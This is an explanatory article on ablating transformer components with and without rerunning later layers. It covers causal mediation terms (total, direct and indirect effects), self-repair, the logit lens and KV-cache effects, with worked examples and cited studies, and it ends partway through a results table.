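# Ablating transformer hidden states without rerunning the later layers: what it shows about cause

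## What does it mean to ablate a hidden state without rerunning the later layers?

Ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a neural network contributes to its output. A researcher removes or overwrites an internal value, lets the network finish its calculation, and compares the output with the normal one. In a language model, the output is a prediction of the next word. The model computes it in a series of layers, each using what the earlier ones produced, so a researcher who overwrites a value partway through has to decide how to treat the later layers. The researcher can rerun them on the altered value, keep the numbers they produced before the alteration, or leave them out of the calculation. Researchers often choose one of the last two options because they take less computation and isolate a single contribution, but the result differs from that of a full rerun.

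### How a transformer arrives at a next word

A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes every position separately). Both add their output to the hidden state and leave what was there in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the state $z$ at position $t$ after layer $l$ as

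$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word component for anything that adds a vector to this sum, whether that is a whole attention layer, one of the heads inside it, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Because the stream is a sum, taking a component out means subtracting one term.

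An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. An output matrix converts this sum into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. MLPs and normalisation steps process each position separately, so a token can affect other tokens only through attention, and only those that come after it.

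After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, also known as the unembedding. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, this step reads

$$\pi_t = \frac{z_t^L}{\sigma(z_t^L)}\, G\, W_U$$

where $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries and $G$ a learned rescaling of each entry. The result $\pi$ holds one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives the probabilities. Apart from $\sigma$, the path from the final state to the logits is linear. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so a change to one term of the sum also rescales all the others.

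### Removing one head from one prompt

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The correct continuation is "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the average difference was 3.56. Three heads in late layers carry out much of the final step. At the last position, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. One of them is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero).

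To find out what head 9.9 contributes, a researcher first does a clean run, passing the prompt through the unmodified model and saving every internal value. The researcher then replaces the head's output, usually in one of three ways.

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in its place. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy.
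- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues took the average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. That keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name, and removes which name it is.
- Resample ablation puts in the output the head had on some other prompt. A single draw can be misleading, so McGrath and colleagues drew on 15 alternative prompts.

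*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of taking the replacement state from an altered version of the same prompt, such as one with the names exchanged. The replacement also has to happen in the right place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output does not remove one particular head, because the output matrix has already mixed the heads together.

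The do-operator is the notation for this kind of swap in causal inference. If $A$ is the head's output and $\tilde a$ is the replacement, then $\pi(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=\tilde a))$ is the vector of logits the model produces on prompt $x$ when $A$ is set to $\tilde a$, regardless of what the earlier layers computed. This expression describes a recomputed ablation, because it fixes only $A$ and every later component runs again on the altered state. To hold the later components fixed, a researcher has to add them to the expression, as in $\mathrm{do}(A=\tilde a, M=m(x))$, where $M$ stands for all the other components and $m(x)$ for their clean-run values. Ablating without rerunning the later layers is therefore an intervention on nearly the whole network.

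### Three ways to bypass the later layers

Let $h$ be the clean hidden state at the last position just after the attention part of layer 9, and let $d$ be the change that the ablation makes to it. With zero ablation, $d$ is the negative of the head's output. Let $\sum u$ be the sum of what the later components add in the clean run, and $\sum u'$ the sum of what they add when they run on the altered state. The procedures differ in the vector that reaches the final normalisation.

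| Procedure | Vector that reaches the final normalisation |
|---|---|
| Clean run | $h + \sum u$ |
| Recomputed ablation | $h + d + \sum u'$ |
| Edited state read straight out | $h + d$ |
| Later components restored to clean values | $h + d + \sum u$ |
| Final state edited (by some change $e$) | $h + \sum u + e$ |

The last three rows are the forms of frozen ablation. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both frozen ablation and ablation that reruns the later layers. The frozen procedure rescales each component's contribution to the output logits and changes nothing else. The other multiplies the component's output by zero before it enters the residual stream, which also removes its effect on all downstream layers.

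Reading scores directly from an edited state applies the logit lens, which treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one by normalising it and multiplying it by $W_U$. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this as pausing the model's computation early, and the same operation on a single component's output is called direct logit attribution. In the example, the researcher takes the state after head 9.9 has written to it, subtracts the head's output, and measures how far the score for "Mary" falls relative to the score for "John". Layers 10 and 11 are not used to compute the scores before or after the subtraction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to setting all later updates to zero. The earlier objection applies here too, since zero is an arbitrary choice if those updates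 are not zero on average.

How much this matters depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction is often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's real one at most layers. Their replacement, the tuned lens, adds a learned linear map and offset at each layer, fitted so that the lens's output matches the model's final output. It predicts that output much better. They also found by ablation that directions with a large effect on the tuned lens's output tend to have a large effect on the model's. But the tuned lens still only approximates the later layers, and it is trained only on unedited states.

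The second form keeps the later layers' outputs in the sum but holds them at their old values. Wang and colleagues call this freezing, which means restoring an activation to its value on the same input before any edit. Studies differ in how much of the network they freeze. When Wang and colleagues measure how a head affects the logits, they freeze every other attention head and recompute the MLPs and the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ran one version with everything downstream frozen and another in which only the normalisation factor was recomputed, and the two gave noticeably different logits. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports zeroing one head while freezing only four later heads, to measure how much of the damage passed through those four. On the most dust-obscured fifth of the data, the estimate was about 3%. Freezing four unrelated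 heads as a control gave −4%, so freezing alone can produce an effect as large as 3%.

If the normalisation factor has the same fixed value $\sigma$ in both cases, the first two forms give the same change in logits, $d\,G\,W_U/\sigma$, because each either omits the later updates or holds them fixed. The changes in probabilities still differ, because the softmax starts from different logits. If $\sigma$ is computed separately for each form, the changes in logits differ too, because the state after layer 9 and the final state differ in size. A recomputed ablation differs from both forms by the difference between $\sum u'$ and $\sum u$, which is the response of the later layers.

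In the third form, the edit comes after the last layer, where only normalisation and readout remain. There are no later layers to rerun, so frozen and recomputed ablation give the same result. Concept erasure, which edits hidden states so that a classifier can no longer predict some property from them, can be applied this way. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) takes a model's representation of the word "ran", removes the information about its part of speech, and feeds the edited vector to the word-prediction layer. Subtracting only one head's clean output at this point would be identical to the second form, but erasure removes the property from the whole accumulated sum, including whatever the last layers added.

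Ablating the final hidden state can miss information that the model used in earlier layers. In the Mary and John prompt, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer head 9.9 and its neighbours away from "John". This has already happened by the end of layer 11, so erasing "John occurred twice" from the final state could leave the logit for "Mary" almost unchanged, even though the model needed that information to predict "Mary".

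### Keys and values from earlier tokens

So far, the edit and the prediction have been at the same position. When they are at different positions, the prediction may also depend on stored keys and values that are out of date. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes, a model usually processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill) and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer. It then generates new tokens one at a time (decoding), looking up the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. This store is called the key-value cache, or KV cache. Using it doesn't change the prediction as long as nobody has edited the hidden states from which the model computed the stored keys and values. Researchers can also edit the cache itself without editing the hidden states, as in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025).

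An edit at one layer and position can change keys and values only in later layers, at that position and the positions after it. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 30 and changed the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29, at the last position before the answer. The answer moved from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that first digit, so the edit could affect the second digit only through the cached keys and values. Because the MLP comes after attention within a layer, the edit could change only the cache entries for layers 30 to 35 at that position. Replacing those entries with the ones from the unedited run restored the original prediction exactly. A researcher who made the same edit but reused the clean cache would therefore have seen no effect on the second digit.

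Li (2026) found the same effect in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*. The prompt contained a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a status field, which Li changed to "shipped" so that the correct action became a refusal. Li then refreshed the keys and values of the field but left those of all later tokens unchanged. The decision hardly changed. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch to the new answer, the result was −0.028 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.137 for Mistral-7B, while recomputing everything after the field gave 1.0. The tokens after the field already carried the old conclusion, and the decision came from them. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are an exception, because the new tokens attend to the updated field. On Qwen3-8B, refreshing the field alone was enough in this case.

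A description of an ablation should therefore say when it applies as well as which layer it affects. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes removing a layer throughout generation from removing it only while the model processes the prompt. *DecodeShare* (2026) likewise treats interventions during prompt processing (prefill) and during decoding as different experiments, and ablates only during decoding with a cache.

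### The narrower question

Most people ablate part of a model to find out whether the model uses it. A frozen ablation measures the direct effect, which is how much the prediction would change if the altered value fed into the output and nothing after it responded. A hidden state can matter to the answer and still have no direct effect. The correct answer may depend on the hidden state at the word "Mary", for example, but if every later component keeps its clean-run value, ablating that state changes the next-token prediction by exactly zero, because information at that position reaches the last one only through attention. A head can also have a large direct effect towards the right token when removing it would barely change the full model's prediction, because later components make up the loss (self-repair) or the same information exists elsewhere. Even ranking components by direct effect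 can mislead. In a run that Huang and Liu had edited to push the answer to 15, they replaced the output of one head in layer 33, and then separately the outputs of the other 31 heads in that layer. The direct effects towards 17 were almost the same, at 0.022 and 0.023 nats (the natural-log unit for log-odds). With the later layers running, the effects were 0.153 and 0.034. When Huang and Liu held the MLP outputs of the last two layers at their values from before the replacement, the gap between the two effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025. They had picked this prompt because the edit changed its answer, and 17 and 15 were nearly tied there to begin with. On a second prompt, holding those MLP outputs fixed reversed the order of the two effects.

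## What quantity does such an ablation measure?

A frozen ablation and a recomputed ablation of the same head can give different numbers and both be correct, because they measure different effects. The names for these effects come from causal mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that separates the routes by which a cause reaches an outcome. For a transformer's logits, the definitions reduce to short sums.

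### Total, direct and indirect effects

Most later work takes its definitions from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, so the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. The total effect is the change in risk when a woman takes the pill and her chance of pregnancy falls as a result. The direct effect is the change when she takes the pill but her chance of pregnancy stays where it was. The indirect effect is the change when she doesn't take it but her chance of pregnancy falls as if she had. If the direct and indirect effects are about equal in size, a trial that measures only the total effect will find almost no change in risk, even though the pill itself promotes thrombosis.

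McGrath and colleagues applied these definitions to transformers, with a component's output $Z$ as the cause and a logit $Y$ as the outcome. Let $\tilde z$ be the replacement for the clean output $z$. Let $m$ be the clean-run values of all the other components, and $\tilde m$ the values they take after the ablation. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=\tilde z)) - Y$$
$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=\tilde z, M=m)) - Y$$
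$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z, M=\tilde m)) - Y$$

where $Y$ on its own is the clean logit. The last line follows Pearl. McGrath and colleagues define $\tilde m$ as the components' values on the replacement prompt, which would also bring in differences between the prompts that have nothing to do with $Z$.

A recomputed ablation measures the total effect, and a frozen ablation that restores every later component measures the direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher saves the later components' outputs from the recomputed ablation, then pastes them into another run where the ablated component has its clean output. Pearl points out that holding variables constant can never isolate an indirect effect, because that leaves the direct link open. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, but a researcher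 can run a transformer on the same prompt repeatedly and copy any value from one run to another.

A direct effect also depends on the values at which the intermediate variables are held. Pearl's natural direct effect holds them at the values they would have had without the treatment, while the controlled direct effect holds them at values the experimenter picks. If a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin, the drug's natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without it, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is nonzero. Restoring later components to their clean values gives a natural direct effect. Reading an edited state directly through the output matrix sets all later updates to zero, so it gives a controlled direct effect.

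Terms such as "indirect effect" can refer to a different experiment when the cause is an edit to the prompt. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. They treated heads and neurons as the mediators. To measure the indirect effect through a head, they kept the original prompt, gave the head the output it has on the edited prompt, and recomputed everything after it. McGrath and colleagues would call this the head's total effect. So a large indirect effect reported for a head may come from an ablation that recomputed the later layers.

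### Why the direct effect needs no second run

Write $c_k$ for the vector that component $k$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, with the token embedding counted as one more component, as Rushing and Nanda do. (McGrath and colleagues leave it out of their formula.) With $W_U[:,i]$ for column $i$ of the output matrix, the logit of token $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \sum_k c_k \cdot w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U[:,i]$$

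Because $\sigma$ depends on all the $c_k$ together, the logit is a sum of separate contributions $c_k \cdot w_i$, one from each component, only if the researcher fixes $\sigma$ at its clean-run value. Then $w_i$ is constant for the prompt. Models with LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm also subtract the mean of the entries and add a learned offset, which changes the matrix slightly and adds a constant but doesn't affect the argument.

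Now replace the output $c_A$ of component A with $\tilde c_A$ and hold all the others. Every other term cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{DE}_i = (\tilde c_A - c_A) \cdot w_i$$

Zero ablation measures $-c_A \cdot w_i$, the negative of the removed vector passed through the output matrix. One saved clean run is therefore enough to compute the direct effect of every head, layer and neuron at that position. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same product for single neurons.

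With resample ablation, the replacement makes its own contribution, $\tilde c_A \cdot w_i$. This is usually small if the replacement comes from unrelated text, and Rushing and Nanda often ignore it. They call the original contribution, $c_A \cdot w_i$, the "direct effect", so in their paper a helpful head has a positive direct effect, although ablating it lowers the logit.

A single logit also has no natural zero point. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component that did only this would have a direct effect of 5 on the correct token's logit but no influence on the prediction. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Taking the difference between two logits, such as those for "Mary" and "John", also cancels the constant.

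### What the later components add

In a recomputed ablation the earlier components stay the same, because nothing flows backwards. The later ones add new vectors $c'_k$ in place of $c_k$. With $\sigma$ still fixed, subtracting the clean sum from the new one gives

$$\mathrm{TE}_i = (\tilde c_A - c_A) \cdot w_i + \sum_{k\ \text{later}} (c'_k - c_k) \cdot w_i$$

The total effect is the direct effect plus the summed changes in the contributions of later components. An influence that passes through ten layers still appears as a change in some vector that a component adds at the last position. McGrath and colleagues call the summed changes the compensatory effect. Rushing and Nanda compute self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. The two quantities agree if the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, but if the normalisation runs again, Rushing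 and Nanda's figure also includes the normalisation's contribution.

The architecture determines which components count as later. Heads in the same layer as A all read the same input, so removing A doesn't change their outputs. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the MLP comes after the attention heads, so its output does change. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP run in parallel, so removing a head first affects an MLP in the next layer.

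Suppose the correct token's logit in a clean run is 4.5. Component A contributes 2.0, a later head B contributes 0.5, a late MLP C contributes −1.0, and everything else contributes 3.0. An early component E writes a vector at right angles to $w_i$, so it contributes zero, but A and B both read what it writes.

| | Clean run | A removed, others frozen | A removed, others recomputed | E removed, others recomputed |
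|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Rest | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Change | | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Removing A with the others frozen lowers the output by 2.0 logits. When the later components run again, B's contribution rises by 0.8 and C's negative contribution shrinks by 0.6. Together these changes offset 1.4 of the 2.0, so the output falls by only 0.6. The same thing happens in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing GPT-2's three name-copying heads changes the margin between the two names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28.

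The indirect effect of removing A is +1.4. To measure it separately, a researcher would leave A at 2.0 and set B to 1.3 and C to −0.4, which gives a logit of 5.9. No ordinary run of the model on this prompt produces that combination, but it is a valid way to measure how much the response of B and C changes the logit.

A frozen ablation of E doesn't change the logit. When the later layers run, removing E lowers the logit by 1.3, more than twice as much as removing A, because A loses its input and B can't compensate without the same information. A therefore has the largest direct effect and E the smallest, but E has a larger total effect than A. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of their model, which had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

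The direct effect can also be much larger than the total effect. The ratio is 3.3 for A, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found two neurons in Pythia-12B with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. They were studying attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of recomputed ablations without running them. Such estimates are unreliable when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is −2.0 and the indirect effect is +1.9, the total is −0.1. An estimate that puts the indirect effect 5% too high gives a total of −0.005, which makes the component look irrelevant. The paper's remedy includes estimates in which one layer at a time keeps its clean output, which removes the cancellation through that layer.

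### Probabilities do not split so neatly

The sums above hold for logits at a fixed scale. Many studies report probabilities instead, and for probabilities the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose only one other token competes with the correct one, and its logit is 3.0 in every run. The correct token then has a probability of 82% in the clean run, 38% when A is removed and the others are frozen, and 71% when A is removed and the others are recomputed. Its probability is 95% when A is kept and B and C take their values from the ablated run. In percentage points, the direct effect of −44 and the indirect effect of +13 add up to −31, but the total effect is −11.

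This happens because the softmax flattens out near 100%. The response of B and C raises the probability by only 13 points while A is present, but by 33 points once A is removed. Pearl's general formula accounts for this difference by defining the total effect as the direct effect minus the indirect effect of going from the ablated state back to the clean one. Here that means leaving A out and returning B and C to their clean values, which lowers the probability from 71% to 38%. Subtracting −33 from the direct effect of −44 gives the correct total effect of −11 points.

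Both figures are reasonable measures of how much the later components contribute. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes how much of an effect is owed to mediation (the 33 points) from how much mediation alone explains (the 13). The two are equal if there is no interaction, that is, if the effect of one change doesn't depend on whether the other has happened. Mechanistic Validity's methods page, *A06 — Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, gives the total as the sum of the direct and indirect effects without stating this condition, although it warns that effects along separate paths may not sum to the total.

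In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove when the interaction is zero. Their cause is an edit to the prompt and their mediator is a component, but the same algebra applies here. The interaction is zero if the outcome is an affine function of the hidden state (linear plus a constant) over the range that the changes cover. Otherwise, it is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the function's greatest curvature in that range. Logits at a fixed scale are affine in the final hidden state, so the effects in the worked example add up exactly. The bound may also explain why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up in GPT-2. Their edits changed a single word, so both changes were small.

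The interaction can dominate for larger edits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested head 9.9, the name-copying head in GPT-2 small, with prompts that contained three unrelated names. Putting the head's clean output into a run on such a prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, while putting its output from such a prompt into the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The later layers ran in both experiments. A total effect therefore depends on the starting run as well as the component, and reporting it as "the importance of head 9.9" omits the starting run.

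### States at earlier token positions

Hidden states at earlier tokens, such as the one at "Mary", have no direct effect on the current prediction. The sum that gives the last position's logit contains only vectors that components added at that position, and a frozen ablation keeps all of them at their clean values.

This rules out nearly all of the places where a researcher might intervene. Kramár and colleagues count about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Only one in 1,024 of them, or about 2.6 million, is at the last position and can have a direct effect on the next token. For earlier positions, the direct effect is zero only on the current prediction. The state at "Mary" can still have a direct effect on the model's prediction of the word right after "Mary".

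A researcher measuring how the state at an earlier position influences the current prediction has to let at least one attention head respond. This gives a path-specific effect, which Pearl's paper defines as the effect of a change that travels only along chosen routes while every other route carries its old value. In the Mary and John prompt, the researcher could overwrite the state at "Mary" just before layer 9, let head 9.9 recompute its output at the last position, and hold everything else at its clean-run value. The change in the logits is the effect along the route from "Mary" through head 9.9 to the output. Path patching, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, works this way. The result is narrower than a total effect, since other heads may read the same state.

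### Removing a direction after the last layer

When the edit comes after the last layer, no later components respond to it, and the whole effect has a closed form. This follows from the fact that multiplying a hidden state by any positive number multiplies RMSNorm's $\sigma$ by the same number, so the normalised state doesn't change. The logits therefore depend only on the direction of the final state, not its length.

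Let $h$ be the final hidden state and $u$ a vector of length one. Removing the direction $u$ gives $h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. Passing $h'$ through the normalisation and the output matrix, and then rearranging, gives

$$\pi' = \frac{\sigma(h)}{\sigma(h')}\left(\pi - \frac{h \cdot u}{\sigma(h)}\, v\right), \qquad v = u\,G\,W_U$$

The vector $v$ has one entry per token in the vocabulary. It depends on the model and the chosen direction but not on the prompt. The prompt determines only the number in front of it, which is larger the more of $u$ the state contains. So the edit first shifts the logits along a fixed vector and then rescales all of them. The rescaling factor is $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $u$. It is never less than 1, because removing a direction can't make the state longer. (If $h$ points exactly along $u$, nothing remains and the formula breaks down.)

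In a simple example, $h = (3, 4)$, $u = (1, 0)$, the output matrix is the identity and there is no learned rescaling. The vocabulary therefore has two tokens, and each entry of the normalised state is a logit.

1. In the clean run, $\sigma$ is the square root of $(9 + 16)/2$, about 3.54, and the logits are (0.85, 1.13).
2. The vector $v$ is (1, 0) and the number in front of it is $3/3.54 = 0.85$. Subtracting gives (0, 1.13).
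3. The edited state is (0, 4), whose $\sigma$ is 2.83. The rescaling factor is $3.54/2.83 = 1.25$, and the final logits are (0, 1.41).

The second token's logit rises from 1.13 to 1.41, although the removed direction contributed nothing to it. Its probability rises from 57% to 80%. With $\sigma$ frozen at its clean value, the probability would have reached 76%, so most of the change comes from the shift and the rest from the rescaling. A researcher who reports a direct effect at the last layer should say whether $\sigma$ was frozen or recomputed, because people use the same name for both measurements.

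The formula also implies that if two tokens have the same entry in $v$, removing $u$ cannot change which has the higher logit. It can only widen the gap between them, as sampling at a lower temperature does. Removing several directions at once can shift the logits along several fixed vectors, one per direction. Replacing the part of $h$ along $u$ with its average also shifts the logits along $v$, but the state can become longer, in which case the rescaling shrinks the gap between two such tokens.

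Rushing and Nanda derive the same shift and rescaling for a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel. The rescaling amplifies what remains of the correct token's logit, so they count it as a source of self-repair.

### Two circuits with a total effect of zero

McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to show that the total effect can be zero for opposite reasons. In both, the input is a number $q$, an early component passes it on as $x = q$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. The ablation sets $x$ to zero. In the erasure circuit, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so $f = -x$. In the self-repair circuit, it adds nothing if $x = q$ and adds $q$ otherwise. With $q = 2$, the output is 0 in the erasure circuit and 2 in the self-repair circuit, both before and after the ablation.

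| Circuit | Run | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Clean | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair | Ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both circuits have a direct effect of −2, an indirect effect of +2 and a total effect of zero, so these numbers can't distinguish them. The circuits differ in the clean run. In the erasure circuit, the later component already cancels $x$, and no value of $x$ would change the output. The total effect of zero is therefore accurate, and a frozen ablation would wrongly suggest that $x$ influences the output. In the self-repair circuit, $x$ supplies the entire output on normal inputs, which a total effect of zero doesn't show.

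Real components rarely fit these categories exactly. In the worked example, B behaves roughly like the self-repair circuit, since it helps more after A is removed, and C behaves roughly like partial erasure. Rushing and Nanda describe a similar partial case, in which one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the earlier component then lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, although no other component has taken over its function.

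Other replacement values can distinguish the toy circuits. With $q = 2$, setting $x$ to 1 instead of 0 leaves the erasure circuit's output at 0, but the self-repair circuit still adds its full 2 and overshoots to 3. Ahmad and colleagues varied upstream neurons in graded steps in four language models. They argue that most apparent self-repair is closer to erasure, in which an opposing contribution exists before the ablation and shrinks in proportion to what the researcher removes.

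## How much does the result change when the later layers are rerun?

Rerunning the later layers can shrink the measured effect of an ablation by more than half, reverse its sign, or show a large effect where the frozen ablation showed none. Sometimes the effect changes very little. The difference depends on the component's depth in the network, the model, the task, and even the individual token, so no fixed correction can convert a frozen result into a recomputed one.

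### Whole layers in a 7B model

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared the two measurements in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they computed the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top-ranked next token. Then they ablated each layer individually, reran the later layers, and measured the change in the same logit, averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

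For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage when the later layers were rerun than when they were frozen. The researchers had expected the rerun to do at least as much damage, because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. The two measurements correlated poorly except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues compared each attention layer's direct effect with the summed response of everything after it. The match was closest at layer 23, where this compensation accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, while the slope of the fitted line measures its size. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so on average the later layers made up only part of the loss. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost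 logit. If a frozen ablation of a middle layer shows a loss of 2 logits, rerunning the later layers gives a loss of about 0.6, less than a third of the frozen figure.

A frozen ablation can still rank prompts fairly well under these conditions. If later layers restore 70% of the loss and the line explains 92% of the variance, the direct effect accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the total effect. The frozen ablation would identify most of the prompts on which the layer matters more than usual, but misstate the size of the effect on each one.

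In the last layers, the direct effect is nearly the whole effect because almost no layers come after them. Early layers have almost no direct effect, so an ablation that doesn't rerun the later layers measures almost nothing.

These results come from one model and one kind of prompt, and removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change. A smaller ablation might cause a smaller or more orderly response.

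### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested that possibility in 2024 by removing one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They ran the models on text from The Pile, the large dataset used to train the Pythia models, with a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For each token, they compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit when they resample-ablated the head and reran the later layers.

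Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it and rerunning the later layers lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, so here it is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be $-0.2$. Rushing and Nanda call that case downstream breakage, because the later components do worse without the head. Frozen ablation understates the damage in that case.

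A typical head has little direct effect on most tokens, so noise would obscure its role in an average over all of them. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged over only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model sizes and families. The repair was partial, and removing a head usually still made the prediction worse. This selection favours tokens on which a head contributes directly to the answer, so the results provide little evidence about heads that help mainly by supplying information to later components.

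Averages also hide wide variation between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, showed self-repair on average, but the amount on a given token ranged from almost none to more than the entire direct effect. When self-repair exceeds the direct effect, the model predicts the token better without the head, although an ablation with the later layers frozen shows a loss. Head 20.14 has substantial direct effects, but they had no clear relation to what happened when the later layers were rerun. The response was therefore irregular even for single heads, and Rushing and Nanda reject any rule of the form "late heads are 70% repaired".

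Rushing and Nanda also warn against quoting self-repair as a percentage. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.01 logits and the later components shift the logit by 0.2, the repair is 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. They tried keeping only the top 2% of tokens and capping each token's percentage between 0 and 100. By this estimate, the final normalisation alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. But the same average could arise if the normalisation made up for everything on 30% of the tokens and nothing on the rest.

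Some of the scatter may come from the ablation itself. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zeroing a neuron, or setting it to its average, removes a different amount of signal on each prompt. They intervened at graded strengths on neurons that help a model judge statements true or false, and the responses of 68 of 81 later directions (neurons and similar units) reliably tracked the strength of the intervention. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The response looks much less erratic in these results than it did to Rushing and Nanda. However, Ahmad and colleagues fitted averages over hundreds of prompts from a single task, so the token-by-token scatter on ordinary text could persist even when the strength is controlled.

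Someone who only wants to sort heads into important and unimportant ones can tolerate a lot of this scatter, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda expect the errors to fall mainly on borderline heads, particularly if some of them are repaired much more than others.

### The same loss in models of different sizes

The most detailed recent comparison uses the Mary and John task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The direct contribution of the same number of heads varies between models, so they adjusted the ablation to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each. They then measured the margin between the two names on 2,000 prompts they had not used to choose the heads.

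| Pythia model | Loss of margin, everything else frozen | Loss of margin, later layers rerun | Loss of margin, only selected later heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
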